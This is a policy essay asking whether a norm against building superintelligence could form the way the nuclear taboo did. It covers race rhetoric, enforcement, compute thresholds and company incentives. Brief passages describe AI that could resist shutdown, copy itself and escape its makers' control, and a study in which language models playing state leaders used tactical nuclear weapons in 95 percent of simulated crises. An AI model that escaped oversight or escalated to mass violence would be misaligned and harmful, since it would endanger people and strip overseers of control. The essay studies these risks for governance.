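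Some of the people doing the work also feared it. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) searched Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb for the reasons scientists gave for building the bomb, and found several that AI developers give now. In 1940 the Birmingham physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls warned that an atomic bomb would probably kill so many civilians that it might be unsuitable for Britain to use. But they saw no better answer to a possible German bomb than "a counter-threat with a similar weapon". The physicist James Chadwick decided in spring 1941 that some country was bound to build the bomb, and began taking sleeping pills. Two years later he became head of the British mission to the Manhattan Project.

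Tallarita concludes that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody is extremely likely to build it. But Rhodes's book is about a bomb that people did build, so it can't show how often such fears prevail. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret before anyone had a bomb. Katja Grace studied the attempt in 2015 and judged his success limited or ambiguous, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 works. Insiders also objected in 1949 and 2026, and most of them kept working. Their objections are evidence of a moral dispute but a poor guide to who will win it.

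Public opinion was more cautious than policy in both periods, but the caution took longer to develop in the nuclear case. Most Americans approved of the atomic bombings in 1945, and majorities for no first use appeared only about ten years later, after fallout had frightened people. The public has been wary of superintelligence from early on. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* reports that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates the 64 percent majority for delay that campaigners cite.

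The forum post *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* attributes much of this wariness to fiction, from *Frankenstein* to *The Terminator*. On this argument, campaigners can build a stigma on fears people already have. But the same stories may make the danger easier to dismiss. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to treat it as science fiction.

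People in the two periods sounded most alike when they talked about rival countries. Gordon Dean spoke of the Soviet Union in 1949, and the congressional commission spoke of China in 2024. In September 2026 Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Zuckerberg has praised policies that "slow geopolitical rivals". The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that a halt would help China, citing Alibaba's roadmap.

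The two arguments rest on different facts. The Soviet Union had just tested a bomb when Dean wrote, whereas Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that American-linked actors had created and promoted the story of a Chinese race almost entirely by themselves, and they note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. Wu's keynotes are some evidence that China is racing, but they show one company's ambition rather than a national program. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, accepts that the companies say they are racing and are moving fast, but doubts that going fast is good even for a selfish competitor.

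Rivalry also helped to create the nuclear taboo, because the Soviet Union gained by turning opinion against American bombs. A government that expected to lose a race to superintelligence would have a similar motive to turn opinion against building it. The *Qiushi* essay on an intelligence explosion may be an early example, or it may express a sincere fear.

### Using a weapon and building a system

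A government that obeys the nuclear taboo keeps its weapons and much of their political value, whereas one that obeyed a ban on superintelligence would have no superintelligence in reserve. According to the commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Non-Proliferation Treaty limits a threat that already exists, while the proposed treaty would prevent one from arising. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has only partly succeeded even at this easier task, since a few countries built bombs outside it.

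A company could try to do what states have done with nuclear weapons since 1945, which is to have them without using them in war, by training a superintelligence and never releasing it. Browne argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that this would not be safe. He writes that a nuclear weapon is "ultimately an instrument rather than an agent" and cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down. If he is right, disapproval has to stop people before anyone has a superintelligence. Oppenheimer's committee wanted to stop the hydrogen bomb at that stage in 1949, but the attempt failed within three months.

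Enforcement is also harder. A state that used the bomb against a nuclear power could expect a nuclear reply, but nobody can reply in kind to a finished superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a substitute called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Hatz counts as a borrowing from nuclear strategy. Rival states would deter one another from a bid for superintelligence by threatening to attack the infrastructure it needs. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. They think war would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly, but by then it may be too late to matter.

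### A harm that people have seen

In *AI and the A-bomb*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) list ten similarities and ten differences between nuclear weapons and AI. One difference is that AI has not yet caused mass deaths. They describe nuclear governance as a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and hope that policymakers will regulate AI without needing a similar catastrophe. Several researchers in Hatz's review also point out that AI lacks the consensus about danger that followed the bombings.

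Feeling horror at a danger may restrain people more than knowing about it. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played the leaders of rival states in simulated crises, and 95 percent of the games included the use of tactical nuclear weapons. One explanation it offers is that the human taboo against using them rests partly on gut reactions, for example to images of Hiroshima. The models had no real victims to consider, so the result is weak evidence of what presidents would do. But it is plausible that gut reactions restrain people, and superintelligence has produced no comparable images.

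Most Americans approved of the bombing of Hiroshima at the time, so it did not create the taboo on using nuclear weapons by itself. Castle Bravo, a nuclear test that went wrong and poisoned bystanders, changed the argument. The closest equivalent in AI so far is the Hugging Face break-in, which frightened employees and executives but did far less harm. A norm can also form before anyone is hurt. Germany outlawed the cloning of human embryos years before Dolly the sheep was born, though hardly anyone stood to gain from cloning people.

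Campaigners can object to the risk of superintelligence without a disaster to point to. Browne recalls that before the first atomic test in 1945, some of its scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. He writes that leading AI scientists now say the opposite about superintelligence, because they see no technical means of controlling systems more intelligent than people. The argument that building it is reckless would hold even if it turned out to be harmless, but will probably persuade fewer people than the fishermen sickened by nuclear fallout did in the 1950s.

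### A detonation and a disputed threshold

Everyone can tell whether a nuclear weapon has exploded. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that possession is also clear-cut. A state either has the bomb or doesn't, and even an old, crude one changes the state's position in the world, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. They allow that superintelligence might bring a sudden, lasting advantage but call it "an ambiguous and unproven concept".

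The political scientist James Fearon goes further and asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is a good answer to people who dismiss the danger, but it doesn't solve the problem for a norm, because people can shame someone for crossing a line only if they can recognize the crossing. According to the forum post *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, the moment when AI becomes decisive will probably be clear only in hindsight.

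In the 1950s Dulles tried to remove the existing distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. Superintelligence has no comparable dividing line. Each new model may be only somewhat better than the last, so no single step looks like the one to forbid.

Governments could choose a substitute line, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a model. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer 2024, RAND) suggests that governance like that for nuclear technology may suit AI that poses serious risks, requires substantial resources and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. The largest AI projects currently fit that description. A computing limit would be arbitrary, but a stigma can attach to a line that experts find crude. People treated a nuclear shell with a yield of 40 tons as different in kind from ordinary explosives, although Dulles thought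 the distinction false.

Smuggling and better algorithms could weaken a line based on chips. Horowitz and Kahn point out that advanced chips are already smuggled past export controls, and Rendall and colleagues expect that algorithmic improvements will eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military forms are often identical and inspectors would have to look into both military and economic secrets. Their paper is one of five in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), which Kreps, Brundage and colleagues collected for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania.

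### Who speaks, and what they gain

Eisenhower had nothing to sell when he compared atomic weapons to bullets, but most people who announce plans to build superintelligence do. Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) adds that the experts who advise on AI safety are closer to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists in government programs were. A company may announce such plans despite some disapproval if doing so attracts investors and recruits, so its open talk is weaker evidence than a president's that no stigma exists. However, a company can lose staff and customers at any time, whereas a president faces voters every four years, so a strong stigma ought to show sooner in business than it did in politics.

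The speakers also differ in how they treat the danger. American officials played down radiation in 1945 because they feared a comparison with poison gas, whereas OpenAI's leaders brought up extinction themselves. Concealment suggests that officials expect disapproval, so the builders' candor might mean that they expect little. They might also see the warning as a duty, or think it makes their product sound powerful. Browne believes the chief executives have since begun to "cloud the issue" to avoid regulation, which fits Altman's essays of 2025 better than Amodei's of 2026.

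Ordinary people had no use for a nuclear weapon, but ChatGPT gained 100 million users within months. Nuclear power also offered the public a benefit, but governments could separate it from bomb-making. Klyman and Piliero explain that a country can run reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing spent fuel, and that the United States has based agreements with nearly 50 countries on that fact. They see no such division in AI, because a system that helps design medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

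Disapproval of superintelligence would therefore have to be directed at a future version of something many people like and use. Campaigners could object only to the future version, as the October 2025 signers did, but then the public would have to care about something it cannot see. If they also attack present AI, they gain allies who are angry about jobs and data centers but lose people who would miss the product.

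### Time and repetition

The nuclear norm had years to develop. Eisenhower made his "bullet" remark nine and a half years after Hiroshima, and Goldwater lost his election 19 years after it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, about 25 years after Hiroshima by McNamara's count. If a norm against superintelligence began with the October 2025 statement and developed at the same pace, the equivalent of Eisenhower's remark would come in the spring of 2035, Goldwater's defeat around the end of 2044 and the treaty in 2050. Altman has said OpenAI is almost certain to build superintelligence by 2035.

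Agreements can come much faster than they did for nuclear weapons, as the ban on land mines showed. But *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) warns that traditional treaties may be too slow for a technology that spreads as fast as software.

The custom of not using nuclear weapons grew because leaders who had the bomb chose, crisis after crisis, not to use it. That repetition is harder to replace for superintelligence. Nobody has yet been able to build it and declined, so no custom of restraint can form. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a small precedent, but the company went on to release a successor.

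Building superintelligence once would probably end the debate over banning it. Browne writes that humanity will not get a second chance to avoid engineering its own extinction. If the first superintelligence turned out well, most of the argument for a ban would disappear. The nuclear taboo, by contrast, developed after two cities had been destroyed, when people could still learn from the experience.

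The record of nuclear non-use may make the taboo look stronger than it is. *AI Arms and Influence* raises the possibility of survivorship bias, because people can study only crises that ended without nuclear use. Rendall and colleagues worry that decades without nuclear war have led governments to behave as if deterrence will work forever. A few years of apparently well-behaved AI could encourage similar complacency.

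### What scholars do with the analogy

Hatz sorts the 43 works into four groups: early control of the bomb, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. None of the groups covers how leaders talked or how a taboo formed. Researchers mostly ask whether AI could have something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and many doubt it because software is harder to monitor than uranium and private companies do most AI development.

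Hatz still defends the analogy. In her account, it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which policies would fail, and makes ambitious proposals thinkable, and none of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike. That is a fair defense for designing policy, but predicting a norm does require likeness, because it assumes that the same causes will operate again. Hatz also repeats a caution from *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) that the nuclear age is a sample of one.

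In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in the American lead. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue in a 2025 RAND study of nuclear history that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. On this reading, shared vulnerability did more than moral disapproval to produce the rule against building nuclear weapons. The leading AI powers have not yet agreed on what vulnerability they share.

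Rendall's history of the bomb is even less encouraging. Security scholars use "macrosecuritization" to mean persuading people that something threatens all of humanity and justifies extraordinary measures. Leading scientists tried this in the 1940s and called for international control, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin apparently never considered it. By the time most people accepted the danger, armies and alliances depended on nuclear weapons and giving them up had become very difficult. The taboo on using the weapons developed after governments had already failed to prevent them from being built. If AI follows the same course, the norm that forms will concern how people use superintelligence after somebody has built it.

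Klyman and Piliero want governments to concentrate on rules for responsible behavior instead of trying to lock down AI development. They cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks. Such rules could work for AI that people can control, but a rule about use would come too late for a system that might escape control.

### The case for an early stage

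Some evidence supports the view that a norm against superintelligence is at an early stage. Norm entrepreneurs have organizations to work from, and legislators in two countries have proposed bans. Those trying to build superintelligence justify themselves at length, which people seldom do when nobody objects. The fact that they have faced no penalty proves little, since Eisenhower easily won re-election the year after his remark about using nuclear weapons. Campaigners against superintelligence may even be ahead of their nuclear counterparts, because they have won broad public sympathy before the technology exists. McNamara thinks a treaty could stigmatize especially dangerous kinds of AI, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty stigmatized building nuclear weapons.

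In 1955, the stigma against nuclear weapons was already affecting decisions, since officials gave it as a reason not to use weapons they wanted to use. By contrast, nobody has shown that moral disapproval has stopped an AI company from training a model. The companies have paused because of accidents, lawsuits and faults in particular models. The present is closer to 1949, when a committee of insiders called the hydrogen bomb evil and the government built it anyway. Unpublished company records might change what we know, as the Council's minutes did for the 1950s, but Coxon's account of what executives say in private points more to fear of the technology than to fear of disapproval.

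### The case against

The opposite case is that superintelligence does badly on all the conditions that separated gas from submarines. Nobody could retaliate in kind against a government that broke a ban. A government that obeyed one would give up an advantage that many of its officials consider decisive, along with the promised medical and economic benefits. Breaches might also go unnoticed if training runs are as easy to hide as Anthropic says. By these tests, a rule against superintelligence resembles the rules on submarine warfare, which governments said they supported for years and dropped when they needed to win.

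The best reply is that a submarine did not threaten the navy that launched it. If superintelligence would escape its makers' control, a government that built it would harm itself, so even a selfish government would have reason to stop and to want others to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* uses game theory to examine this possibility, and its subtitle suggests that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. The argument works only if leaders believe that loss of control is likely. Such a moratorium would rest on prudence, so it could end as soon as a government trusted its engineers to keep the system under control.

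Officials might pursue superintelligence even if they believe it is dangerous. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang about the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. Officials who think that way could accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind.
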